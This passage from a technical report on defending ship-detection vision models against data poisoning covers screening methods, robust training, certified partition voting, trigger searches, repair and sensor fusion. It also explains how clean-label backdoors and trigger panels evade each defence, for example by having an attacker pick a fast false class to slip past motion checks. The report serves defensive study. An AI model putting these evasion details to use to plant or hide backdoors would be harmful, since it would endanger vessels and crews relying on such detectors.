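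Ship video causes further problems. If an attacker supplies 178 poisoned frames of one craft, the nearest neighbours of each frame will probably be the other 177, which carry the same label. Other boats nearby can outvote those frames only if *k* is above 354. But a large *k* can cause the program to flag genuine images of rare classes. Han and colleagues set *k* to the number of images per class, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The average class in SMD-Plus has about 25,400 objects. With *k* at that size, a genuine ferry could have at most 3,430 ferries among its neighbours, so the program would flag practically every ferry in the dataset.

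The attack with an unknown class should also escape a nearest-neighbour check. If every picture of the new drone is labelled "boat", each picture's nearest neighbours are other pictures of the drone with the same label, so the labels don't conflict.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two other methods look for a separate group inside each class. They need a network trained on the suspect data, but the developer can discard that network after screening.

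Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, such as "ferry", and records the values that the network's last layers produce for each. It uses these values to split the images into two groups, then flags the smaller one. This suits backdoors such as BadNets, in which the poisoned "ferries" are other boats with a trigger added, and the network processes them differently from real ferries. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, list near-perfect results for the method on backdoors in CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, but warn that it fails when poisoned and clean images don't form distinct groups.

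In a ship dataset, the smaller group could easily contain no poisoned images. For the ten ferry clips in SMD-Plus, the split might only separate one night clip from nine daytime ones.

Spectral signatures use the spread of the features instead:

1. Record the feature vector f(x) of every image in the class and subtract the class mean μ.
2. Find the direction v in which the vectors vary most.
3. Give each image the score (v · (f(x) − μ))², which is large if it lies far out in that direction.
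4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train again.

The method works if the poison itself causes the greatest variation. Let *p* be the poisoned share of the class and D the distance between the average clean image and the average poisoned one. If both groups have the same internal spread, the poison adds

*p*(1 − *p*)D²

to the variance along the line between them. Suppose clean ferries have a variance of 1 along that line but 4 in some other direction, perhaps because of changing daylight. The poison's direction comes out on top only when 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)D² exceeds 4. With 5 per cent of the class poisoned, D must be above 7.9. With 0.5 per cent, it must be above 24.6. If the poison is closer than that, the program ranks the ferries by daylight and removes the darkest or brightest.

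SPECTRE, a later version, reduces this problem by estimating how clean images vary and rescaling the features so that this variation is equal in every direction. In the example, the 4 would become 1, and the poison would stand out at a much smaller distance.

Han and colleagues tested these methods on four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned a tenth of one class, or 1 per cent of CIFAR-10. The first, Narcissus, uses a strong trigger that the attacker designs without seeing the victim's training data. The other three are variants of Wicked Oddities, in which the attacker keeps an ordinary trigger but carefully chooses which images to put it on. The table also includes FLARE, which looks for unusual activity in all of the network's layers. The figures are attack success rates after screening and retraining.

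| Attack | No screening | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |

Wicked Oddities completely defeats activation clustering and, with the BadNets trigger, almost completely defeats SPECTRE. FLARE seems to do best, but it discards so much clean data that accuracy on ordinary images falls to between 46 and 55 per cent. Screening results therefore need to include both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly concludes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks.

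### Reconstruction error and AutoDetect

Researchers have tested most of these methods on classifiers, but Liezenga and colleagues designed AutoDetect for military object detection. It looks for visible patches in the images and doesn't need access to the detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary things well but strange patterns badly.

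Liezenga and colleagues trained theirs on COCO. The screening then works as follows:

1. Rebuild a small set of clean images from the developer's own field and measure the error at each pixel.
2. Average the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, moving one pixel at a time, and fit a normal distribution to these averages.
3. Rebuild the suspect image and find its worst square.
4. Flag the image if that error lies above a chosen percentile of the distribution. They suggest the 95th or higher.

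An image of 320 by 320 pixels contains 87,616 overlapping squares, and the program scores the image by the worst of them. A threshold at the 95th percentile therefore won't necessarily flag 5 per cent of clean images. The developer has to measure that rate separately.

Half of the test images were untouched originals, and the other half were copies poisoned with a colourful patch of 25 by 25 pixels at a random place. The reported metric is the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

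| Method | COCO | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) | MilCivVeh (military and civilian vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD, which finds and removes patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM, from factory inspection | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| TRACE, which tests a trained model | 0.924 | 0.939 | – |

The TRACE figures come from its developers' paper, so the comparison with AutoDetect is less direct. Three other methods from factory inspection scored about 0.5 on COCO. Liezenga and colleagues think such methods depend on all clean images looking alike, as photographs of one product do.

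AutoDetect needed only 99 clean images from MilCivVeh to set its reference, few enough for a small team to check by hand. That requirement would be practical for a ship developer, but nobody has reported testing AutoDetect on sea images. Spray, foam and glitter on the water might be hard to reconstruct and cause false alarms.

The method is less reliable on small patches. With the standard 25-pixel squares, the AUROC falls to 0.80 for a patch 20 pixels wide, 0.53 for 15 pixels and 0.50 for 10. Smaller squares raise the score for the 10-pixel patch to only 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches affect a model enough to matter. But when they used BadDet, a backdoor attack on object detectors, against YOLOv10 and poisoned 30 per cent of the images, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, at 39 per cent compared with 17 to 24 per cent for the larger patches.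 They suspect that false labels caused many of these errors, since the poisoned model also misclassified images without any patch, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous a small patch is.

Distance would shrink a real panel in the same way. In a 320-pixel-wide image from the camera described earlier, the largest Plymouth panel would span 10 pixels at 55 metres. AutoDetect would therefore probably miss most triggers that an attacker displayed to a passing ship's camera.

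Liezenga and colleagues also don't expect AutoDetect to work well against poison without a patch, such as feature collision or gradient matching. They didn't retrain the detector without the flagged images, so it isn't known whether AutoDetect would catch enough poison to stop the attack.

### Newer screening methods

SAGE starts from a few images that an expert has already examined. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network that had trained on a separate dataset compares each suspect image with these 22. The suspect's score is

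g = Σ eᵗˢ (over the poisons) / Σ eᵗˢ (over all 22 images)

where *s* is the similarity between the suspect and a verified image, and *t* controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if g is at least 0.5. Suppose the suspect has a similarity of *a* to both poisons and *b* to all 20 clean images. It gets removed when *t*(*a* − *b*) is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. An image can therefore resemble the poisons only slightly more than the clean images and still count as poisoned if *t* is large.

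The table shows how many of the dataset's 500 poisons each method found with a pixel budget of 8, followed by the total number of images it removed. Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they seem, and Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked. EPIC drops images that stand apart from the others during training.

| Method | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
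| Deep k-NN | 34 of 221 | 65 of 252 | 19 of 205 |
| Meta-Sift | 37 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |
| EPIC | 388 of 9,192 | 448 of 9,243 | 58 of 19,405 |
| SAGE | 490 of 995 | 500 of 847 | 482 of 844 |

These counts are better evidence than the attack success rates in the same paper. Against gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed only 205 images and left 481 poisons in the data, yet clean accuracy fell from 95 to 90 per cent and attack success fell from 75 to 10 per cent. Removing 0.4 per cent of the images shouldn't cause either drop. All the screened models in that test lost four to seven percentage points of accuracy, so they may have been trained under different settings from the unscreened ones, and those settings alone could have weakened the attack.

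SAGE's main difficulty is that it needs confirmed poisons. A developer who has just discovered an attack may have two, but a developer checking a new dataset as a precaution usually has none. The clean examples must also cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when they took the same number from each class. For SMD-Plus, two per class would mean only 14 clean objects, but these must include kayaks and sailboats.

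On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack fell from 30 to 10 per cent. A developer may therefore not have to find every poison, although the drop represents only four fewer successful attacks in 20 trials.

Gupta and Passerone trained simple classifiers to tell poisoned images from clean ones, using features from ImageBind, a large public network. The best classifier made no mistakes on held-out images, even when trained on only 100 of the 1,000 available. The task was easy, though, because half of the images were poisoned and the poison was PGD noise with a large budget, 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. They designed the noise to fool an already trained model, so the result is weak evidence about whether the classifiers would detect subtler poison designed to influence training.

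Many methods also require the developer to decide in advance how many images to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) avoids this for captioned images, such as those scraped from the web. It ranks the image-caption pairs by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide which pairs to remove and how many, without knowing what fraction of them is poisoned.

### The Plymouth detector and the problem of rare poison

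Walter and colleagues built their own poison detector, a neural network that flags unusual images. On unseen data, 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged 71 per cent of all the poisoned images (its recall).

The recall should carry over to a dataset with similar poison, but the precision won't, because it depends on how common poison was in the test. Walter and colleagues don't report that share. If it was *m*, then the detector's false-positive rate, the share of clean images that it wrongly flags, was

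F = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *m* / (1 − *m*)

For a test that was half poisoned, this gives 0.71 × 0.12 / 0.88, or 9.7 per cent. An even mix is only a guess, though a reasonable one, since both Liezenga and colleagues and Gupta and Passerone used one. The table shows results for the detector on 10,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned. In every row, it catches 71 of the poisoned images and misses 29.

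| Poisoned share of the original test | False-positive rate | Clean images flagged | Precision on the 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.7% | About 960 | 7% |
| 10% | 1.1% | About 107 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 10 | 88% |

In the first row, precision falls from 88 per cent to 7 per cent, although the detector hasn't changed. Clean images now outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on clean images produces more false flags than correct ones. At the 0.1 per cent poisoning rate in the ship's threat model, a set of 10,000 images would contain 10 poisoned ones. The detector would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 970 clean images.

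When poisoned images are rare, even an accurate screening method can flag mostly clean ones. AutoDetect was 95 per cent accurate on VOC2007 when half the images were poisoned. If its errors were equally common on clean and poisoned images, then in a dataset of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would catch 95 of the poisoned images but also flag 495 clean ones. Only 16 per cent of the flagged images would be poisoned. Papers on screening should therefore report the false-positive rate, and developers should measure it on trusted footage from the ship's own cameras.

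A reviewer then has to check the roughly 1,030 images that the Plymouth detector flags, which is manageable because it would take less than nine hours at 30 seconds each. The bigger limitation is that reviewers can miss subtle poison. A coloured pattern like the one the Plymouth team pasted onto images is easy to spot. If the poison were subtle and clean-label, a reviewer who missed 86 per cent of it, as the annotators did, would confirm only about 10 of the 71 poisoned images and return the rest to the dataset.

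The developer could delete everything the detector flags, but the 960 clean images among them wouldn't be a random sample. A detector that looks for unusual images will probably flag unusual scenes, such as a kayak in fog or a lifeboat under tow. One that has learned to find multicoloured patterns may flag ships with signal flags or sailboats with bright sails. Deleting these images would remove the scenes with the fewest examples in the dataset, and the model could become worse at detecting kayaks even if nobody had attacked it.

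Walter and colleagues suggest using the detector to highlight images for further inspection, which seems right. For video, it makes sense to count the flags by clip and by supplier. In a fully poisoned clip of 178 frames, the detector should flag about 126, compared with about 17 in an ordinary clean clip. However, it might also flag nearly every frame of a clean but foggy clip, because neighbouring frames look alike. The developer can check where the few clips with the most flags came from and ask the supplier for the original recordings. If a suspicious clip contains a rare class, it's better to replace it with new footage than just to delete it.

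### Official guidance and rules

Current guidance concentrates on securing the data. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI published advisory guidance, *AI Data Security*, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, track provenance, verify files with cryptographic hashes, digitally sign approved revisions and control access. It lists poisoned data as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data, and recommends checking for anomalies before training.

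Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and against tampering with pretrained components. But in the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty mostly doesn't apply directly to merchant ships. For equipment under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, which has its own safety rules, the Act only requires the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it sets standards. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes the management of road traffic but not shipping. Article 15 can apply directly to recreational craft, for instance when AI is a safety component that needs an outside assessment. Systems that serve exclusively military purposes are exempt.

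The IMO's MASS Code for autonomous cargo ships is still voluntary. Until the binding version takes effect, a shipowner can write these precautions into the purchase contract, for example by requiring the developer to supply the provenance record, the signed list of hashes and the measured false-positive rate of any screening.

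## Training, testing and deploying a model that may contain poison

If screening misses 50 altered ferry pictures, the developer can still limit how much a few images change the model during training, search the finished model for faults, and design the ship's systems so that one wrong label does little harm. Research on training and repair has mostly used classifiers and small photographs, so estimates of how much these methods would reduce a ship detector's performance are partly guesswork.

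### Training that limits each sample's influence

The cheapest measure is stronger augmentation. Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the label λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between the two images in proportion to area. With either method, the network seldom trains on a whole poisoned image with its full label. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, found that both methods greatly weakened several attacks. In their backdoor test, CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9 per cent. But an attacker who prepares the poison with the same augmentation can recover much of the lost success, as happened with gradient matching.

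Gradient clipping works on the training step. The program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each image, shortens any that is longer than a limit C, and adds random noise to the average:

step direction = average of [ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) ] + noise

If seven gradients in a batch of eight images have length 1 and the poisoned one has length 20, the poisoned gradient contributes 20/27 of the total length. Clipping with C = 1 reduces its share to 1/8. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones, and that clipping gradients and adding noise weakened nearly all the attacks tested.

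This procedure comes from differential privacy, which comes with a proof that changing one training sample changes the probability of any given outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small extra term. (Here ε is a privacy budget and has nothing to do with pixels.) At the usual settings, this bound is too loose to be much use against poison. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, compared with about 95 per cent for ordinary training. At that ε the factor for a single sample is already 2,981, so the evidence for any practical protection comes from experiments rather than the proof.

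Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training reduces accuracy much more for under-represented groups. An image from a rare class, such as a kayak, produces a large gradient while the model still misclassifies it, much as a poisoned image does, and clipping shrinks both gradients.

Adversarial training has to be adapted to defend against data poisoning, and Geiping and colleagues did this in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). At each training step, their method selects some images as stand-in targets, alters others in the batch to attack them, and then trains the model on all of them with their correct labels. They report that this defence remained effective against attackers who knew about it, and that it reduced accuracy less than either clipping with noise or ordinary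 adversarial training.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that ordinary adversarial training, which hardens networks against test-time attacks, made them easier to backdoor.

| Method | Protection | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup or CutMix | Weakens several attacks | None or a gain, in Borgnia and colleagues' tests |
| Clipping with noise | Weakens most attacks, but the formal guarantee is nearly empty at ε = 8 | About 95% → 81% on CIFAR-10, and worse for rare classes |
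| Adversarial training against simulated poisons | Weakens targeted attacks and backdoors | A smaller loss than the methods above and below it |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Resists test-time changes, but may help backdoors | 95% → 87% on CIFAR-10, for Mądry and colleagues' larger network |

The closest evidence for ship detectors comes from Walter and colleagues, whose experiment involved adversarial patches but no poison. They added 197 patched images to their camera model's training set, about a tenth of the total. The model's average squared error under patch attack fell only from 0.254 to 0.199, and its normal accuracy dropped slightly.

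A sensible default is therefore to use strong augmentation and retrain the whole network, since feature-collision attacks work well when only the last layer is retrained. Clipping is worth trying if the developer compares kayak and sailboat scores before and after.

### A vote among separately trained models

Unlike these methods, certified defence by partition gives a useful guarantee when 50 poisoned pictures have been missed. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Each poisoned picture is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model.

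Take 250 models, of which 160 answer "boat", 70 answer "ferry" and 20 something else. In the worst case, each altered sample turns one "boat" vote into a "ferry" vote, which cuts the lead of 90 by two. After 44 alterations the score is 116 to 114. After 45 it is 115 to 115, so the answer survives 45 alterations if ties go to "boat" and 44 if they don't. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the number of safe alterations is

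(n₁ − n₂)/2 if ties go to the winner, or (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2 if not, rounded down

The attack may be of any kind, and the attacker may know everything about the models, but the rule that assigns samples to parts matters. If the rule depends on the pixels, altering a picture can move it from one part to another. This corrupts two models, so the answer is safe against only 22 alterations. Assigning samples by a fixed file number avoids this, provided the attacker can't change the number.

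Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the method for deep networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They measured poisoning by the number of samples inserted or deleted. The last column gives the number of such changes that still left at least half of the test images correctly classified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
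| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose correct classification is guaranteed to survive a stated number of changes to the training set. On CIFAR-10 it is about 50 per cent at nine changes. Nine of 50,000 training images is 0.018 per cent, well below the 0.1 per cent in the ship's threat model. Splitting the training data into more parts doesn't help here, because each of the 250 models is trained on only 200 images and is right about a third of the time.

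Later work has improved the figures without changing that trade-off:

- *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) trains models on overlapping groups of small parts. It raised certified accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a set of German traffic signs.
- *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. In the example above, the 20 models that said neither "boat" nor "ferry" would then have a say. Certified accuracy rose by up to 3 to 4 points, and by 12 to 27 points when the researchers started from a stronger version of the original method.
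- *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* doubled the number of poisons withstood on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, just by changing the augmentation.

According to the conjecture, if a learner needs at least n samples to classify a given picture correctly and the training set has N, no defence should withstand much more than N/n poisoned samples. Ships are a hard case because N can be very small, as it is for kayaks.

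Even a large ship dataset leaves few images per model when it is divided among many models. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, merged four public ship collections with pictures of uncrewed attack craft, which gave 22,804 training images. Dividing these among 250 models would leave about 91 images for each. The attack craft appear in only 261 images altogether, or about one per model.

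Video makes the split harder still. If the developer assigns single frames to parts at random, one poisoned clip of 178 frames reaches about 127 of the 250 parts, far more than the 45 that the guarantee covers. Keeping whole clips together solves this, but Kim and colleagues had only 37 training clips, so there can be at most 37 models. Ferries appear in only ten clips of the whole dataset, so at least 27 models would never have seen one. The vote could hardly ever label anything a ferry, whether it was the pirate's boat or a real ferry.

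Voting is harder with detectors because each one outputs a set of boxes, and the developer needs a rule for deciding which boxes from different models refer to the same boat. Running many detectors is also slow. The unprotected system that Walter and colleagues timed took about 0.1 seconds per inference, so running 250 such models in turn would take 25 seconds, during which a boat at 20 knots covers about 250 metres. And if all the models start from the same public weights, a backdoor in those weights reaches every model, which the proof doesn't allow for.

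Voting among a few models may still be useful. Five detectors, each trained on a different supplier's data, offer little certified protection, but comparing their outputs would show the developer which objects only one of them misclassifies.

### Testing the finished model

Testing starts with the trusted footage. For each class, the developer needs recall, precision and the number of different craft used to measure them. If a model correctly names all 59 different boats in a test, its error rate for boats like those is probably below 5 per cent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Like any test on clean data, this gives almost no evidence about whether the model responds to a trigger.

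The mug backdoor had little effect on the detector's measured accuracy in five of the six variants that Liu and colleagues trained. Those five had an mAP(0.5) between 70.0 and 72.2 per cent, against 72.2 for a clean detector, yet the mug triggered the backdoor in 79 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, averaged over positions in the image. The sixth variant, which makes the detector report nonexistent objects of arbitrary classes, had a noticeably lower mAP(0.5) of 64.4 per cent.

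The attacker's training minimises two losses, and clean accuracy reflects only the one over clean images. Two models can therefore give the same predictions on every test image but differ whenever a mug is in view.

Someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) used digital signatures to build such backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The publisher of pretrained weights has this control over training, unlike a poisoner who only supplies images.

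Short of that extreme, a developer can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao, Shan and colleagues, 2019) takes each label *t* in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes clean images receive it:

minimise the average of L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, t) + λ|m| over m and Δ

Here Δ is the pattern, *m* is a mask that sets where and how strongly to apply it, and |m| is the size of the mask. Making the model classify every kind of vessel as a "ferry" should take a large patch unless the model has a backdoor, in which case the search should find a patch about as small as the trigger.

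Suppose the seven SMD-Plus classes need masks of size 90, 110, 20, 100, 95, 105 and 85 (invented figures), with 20 for "ferry". The median size is 95, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of about 14.8. It flags any label whose mask is more than two units below the median. The ferry mask is 75 below the median, or about five units, so Neural Cleanse flags "ferry".

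The search can miss a large trigger, such as a coloured sail, because its mask is also large and doesn't stand out. It can also miss a trigger that affects only boats, because it looks for one patch that works on every class. Searching each pair of classes separately would fix that, but it would take 42 searches instead of seven. With so few classes, the median is also unreliable, and "ferry" might need a small mask only because boats and ferries look alike. A flagged label is a reason to investigate, and the same search should be run on a clean model trained on trusted footage for comparison.

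In object detectors, a trigger may affect only some of the boxes in a picture, so a search for triggers that treats all boxes equally can fail. *Django* (Shen, Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to the boxes that react most. On 168 detectors, it was up to 38 per cent more accurate than six earlier methods at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

Walter and colleagues point to two alternatives. Detector Cleanse checks a detector's input images for triggers. A method by Hossain and Oates extracts features from a model's weights and passes them to a classifier trained to recognise backdoored networks. Training that classifier presumably requires many clean and backdoored ship detectors, which few developers have.

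Trials on the water can test triggers that the search would miss. The same boat should make each approach twice in the same light, once plain and once with an unfamiliar panel, flag or sail. Since the Plymouth backdoor worked best with large, bright panels and the sun behind the uncrewed vessel, those conditions should get the most runs. A second detector, trained on separate data, should run on the same approaches as a control.

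Reifschneider's results suggest how a panel can affect a clean model. He optimised patches for the hulls of attack craft and applied them digitally. The patches hid the craft in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the type of detector, and in 5 to 8 per cent when the detector had an unfamiliar design. No patch in the 420 configurations made the detector classify a hostile craft as harmless. If a detector misses a boat carrying a panel, the cause may therefore be an ordinary weakness in the model. The developer should suspect a backdoor if a plain flag reliably makes the detector classify a boat as a ferry.

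Panels cannot cover every possible trigger. Neither the search nor the panels will help against targeted poison that has no trigger. The useful trial for that kind of poison uses many different small boats on many approaches.

### Fine-tuning, pruning, unlearning or retraining

If a test finds a fault, fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little longer on clean images, can still leave a backdoor in place. Suppose one unit in the network responds only to the trigger and outputs zero on every clean image. With the usual activation function, the gradient for all of that unit's weights is zero on clean images, so fine-tuning never changes those weights. Real backdoors share units with normal features, so fine-tuning often weakens them but doesn't guarantee their removal.

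Pruning deletes units that stay inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) showed that an attacker can defeat this by making the backdoor use the same units as clean images. The paper then combined pruning with fine-tuning, which in some cases cut attack success to zero while reducing clean accuracy by 0.4 per cent. For a ship model, the clean images must include every class. If they contain no kayaks, the units that recognise kayaks will be as inactive as those that recognise a trigger, and pruning could delete them too.

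For detectors, *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024) presents a method that compares the part that proposes regions with the part that classifies them, resets whichever seems to carry the backdoor, and fine-tunes the result. The method removed backdoors much more often than fine-tuning alone and lowered clean accuracy by less than 4 per cent. But the tests covered two-stage detectors, and YOLO doesn't have those two separate parts.

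Unlearning is meant to cancel the effect of particular training samples without retraining the model from scratch. A developer who has reconstructed a trigger can paste it onto clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model further on them. How well this works depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. Other methods start from a list of poisoned samples. Pawelczyk, Di, Lu and colleagues tested several of these in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), and none reliably removed the poison's effect from image classifiers or language models, even with ample computing power.

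Retraining from clean weights without the poison is the dependable repair, but only if the developer has found nearly all of it. Goel, Prabhu, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested what happens otherwise in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. With only part of the manipulated data identified, most methods failed, and so did complete retraining on what was left. This is a good reason to remove a suspect supplier's whole contribution instead of only the flagged frames. (A developer who has trained separate models for a vote has to retrain only those whose parts contained the contribution.)

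After any repair, the developer should measure attack success with the known or reconstructed trigger, as well as clean accuracy for each class. Good accuracy alone does not show that the repair worked, because a poisoned model can also have good accuracy.

### Combining camera, radar and AIS

A model that passes all these tests may still be poisoned, so the ship shouldn't act on the camera's label alone. Walter and colleagues' 2025 study built a system around that idea, which they call Data Fusion Cyber Resilience, using data from the Bauza. Three small YOLOv8 detectors read the camera image, the radar display and the AIS display. Three checks then adjust each detector's confidence:

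1. Do other sensors report a contact that should be visible to them?
2. Are the positions consistent? A 3 × 3 matrix converts a position on the radar or AIS display into a position in the camera image, with an allowance for error.
3. Do the details fit? A small classifier compares the vessel's size in its AIS message with the size of its radar echo, so a buoy can't pose as an oil tanker.

The final score is

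C = C₀ ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃, kept between 0 and 1

where C₀ is the detector's own confidence. Each δ is a fixed amount that the developer chooses, for example 0.3, added for a pass and subtracted for a failure. The system shows the operator this score and doesn't delete contacts itself.

The table gives the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one), so lower values are better.

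| Test | Ordinary detectors | Combined system | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, 300 scenes | 0.171 | 0.121 | – |
| Altered pixels, 100 scenes | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | – |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | – |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | – |

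The perfect scores apply to a patch that fools one sensor and to a single false contact. With three or five false contacts, the error fell by only 20 to 29 per cent, perhaps because some of them happened to support one another. JPEG compression did better against altered pixels. However, Walter and colleagues warn that it was less consistent and can erase distant boats. The extra checks raised inference time from about 0.1 to 0.28 seconds.

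All of these were test-time attacks or false signals. Walter and colleagues excluded poisoning from their experiments and say only that the system could plausibly help against it, for instance when a poisoned camera model misclassifies a buoy as a tanker.

That inference is reasonable for a buoy and a tanker but much weaker for a boat and a ferry. The attacks in the table made the system see things that weren't there, so the other sensors detected nothing. Because the pirate's boat is real, radar confirms an object in the right place, and the first two checks would probably raise the confidence of the wrong label. With δ = 0.3, passing both would raise a mistaken "ferry" from 0.4 to 1.0. Only the size comparison could catch the mistake, and it requires an AIS message.

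The three detectors are also less independent than three sensors. Each was trained on labelled screen images, so an attacker with access to the development storage might poison all three training sets. Raw radar range and bearing are safer evidence than the output of a second trained model.

Lowering a score when sensors disagree creates an opposite danger. A real inflatable boat with no AIS and a faint radar echo could fail all three checks, which at δ = 0.3 would reduce a confidence of 0.9 to zero. If the collision-avoidance system ignored low scores, it would ignore the boat. The ship should be more careful about a contact when its sensors disagree, whatever the score.

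### Checking a vessel's class against its motion

Radar measures how a vessel moves but can't distinguish a boat from a ferry. Reifschneider tested whether this motion data is enough to expose a disguised craft approaching a port. A shore camera assigns the vessel a class, and two checks compare that class with the vessel's radar track. One flags a vessel that moves faster than is usual for its class, and the other flags one that approaches the protected site faster than is usual. For recreational craft, the limits are 21.9 and 10.9 knots.

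He set the limits using AIS tracks from the US coast during one week of June 2023, aiming for false alarms in 5 per cent of harmless approaches. No public recordings of attacks exist, so he took real approaches and replaced the last part of each with a simulated run at the target. The results below are for craft labelled recreational that began the run within 4 nautical miles.

| Simulated run | Speed check | Closing-rate check | Median warning |
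|---|---|---|---|
| Straight in, 15 knots | 12% | 94% | – |
| Straight in, 20 knots | 12% | 95% | – |
| 60 degrees off the direct line, 20 knots | 11% | 27% | None |
| 70 degrees off, 30 knots | 99% | 27% | 8.2 min |
| 60 degrees off, 20 knots, then a turn at 1 nautical mile | 12% | 93% | 0.5 min |

In the third row, a 20-knot craft that keeps an angle of 60 degrees to the direct line closes at 20 × cos 60°, or 10 knots, just under the 10.9-knot limit. An attacker that starts 6 nautical miles out and stays below the limit needs at least 31 minutes to approach, though a late turn can still leave the defender with half a minute.

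Together the two checks raised false alarms in 4.9 per cent of harmless encounters, but in 12.3 per cent of those with recreational craft. A ship that met 40 recreational craft in a day would get about five false alarms.

This study is closer to poisoning than the Plymouth one, although neither poisoned a model. It assumes that the label from the camera is already wrong, and the motion checks work the same way whether paint, a patch or bad training data caused the error.

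However, the class-specific limits leave a gap in the piracy scenario. Passenger ferries are fast, so their limits are 29.8 knots for speed and 28.0 knots for closing rate. A pirate boat heading straight in at 20 knots would probably raise an alarm if the classifier labelled it a recreational craft, but not if it labelled it a ferry. An attacker who can choose the false label will therefore choose a fast class. Reifschneider also tried a single closing-rate limit of 14.1 knots for every class, which would catch that boat but flagged 12 of 151 harmless ferry encounters. That many false alarms seems acceptable where poisoned labels are a concern.

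The limits won't work unchanged on a moving ship, because a ship making 12 knots closes at 17 knots on a pleasure boat coming the other way at 5 knots, even when neither is at fault. The developer would have to recalculate the limits from the ship's own encounters. The tests also used AIS tracks in place of radar throughout, so they lacked radar's noise and lost contacts. The 121 main test runs, 104 of them with recreational craft, came from only 56 real trips.

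### Fallback and rollback

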